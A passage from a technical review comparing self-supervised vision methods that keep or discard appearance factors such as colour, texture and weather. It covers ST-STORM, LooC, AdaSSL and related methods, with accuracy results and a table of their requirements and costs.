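| I-JEPA | 0.873 | 0.920 |

Task mismatch predicts the gap between the two ST-STORM encoders on weather, but not I-JEPA's score. I-JEPA isn't trained to ignore colour changes, yet it did worse than MoCo-v3, which is. The two use different architectures, so the comparison isn't clean, but avoiding invariance was evidently not enough to keep weather information. In an ablation, removing Style-JEPA lowered the weather score by 5.45 points, so the style encoder's success depends on how it learns appearance as well as on not being trained to discard it. The melanoma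 lead of 1.7 points comes from only 1,000 test images and could be partly chance.

On ImageNet with all the labels, the content encoder scored 75.4%, compared with 73.8% for MoCo-v3. Adding the appearance encoder raised the score to 78.4% but nearly doubled the model's size. With 1% of the labels, the combination scored 68.8% and the content encoder alone scored 69.1%, so appearance features helped recognition only when the classifier had enough labels to learn how to use them.

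### What each method needs, and who chooses

The accuracy changes below come from different datasets and baselines, so they indicate only whether each method paid a noticeable price in recognition.

| Method | Needed before training | How the task chooses | Change in recognition | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LooC | a list of factors to keep | classifier weights | −1.8 points with colour and rotation kept | one extra view per factor, plus one projector each |
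| Layered invariance | an order of importance for the augmentations | classifier weights | +0.2 | eight views per image, extra layers in training |
| Amortised invariance | a list of augmentations or groups | learns a descriptor from labels | none on average (vision transformer) | every task has to rerun the encoder as its descriptor changes |
| ContextSSL | exact transformation settings | user supplies examples | −4.9 | a transformer processes the context |
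| AdaSSL | pairs that differ in useful ways | classifier weights | +3.4 on moving digits | small networks to infer r, often a third view |
| ST-STORM | a division into appearance and content | user picks an encoder, or a classifier combines them | +1.6 for the content encoder | 162 million parameters in training, 20–24 million per encoder afterwards |

All six methods postpone the choice among factors, but a designer still has to decide which factors to include. LooC cannot give a separate space to a factor that nobody listed, and AdaSSL's training gives little benefit for keeping a factor that always varies independently within its pairs.

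Leaving that choice to labelled data can favour the wrong factor. Xiao and colleagues joined LooC's fully invariant output to the outputs that keep colour, rotation or texture, trained classifiers on clean photographs, and tested them on clean photographs and on ones corrupted by noise, blur or simulated weather. On the corrupted photographs, accuracy was 48.0% with the invariant output alone, 52.6% with rotation added and 44.1% with texture added. On clean photographs, adding texture raised accuracy from 78.5% to 80.3%, so a classifier trained on them is likely to rely on texture. A user who expects fog or a dirty lens has to leave texture out deliberately or include such photographs among the labelled examples.
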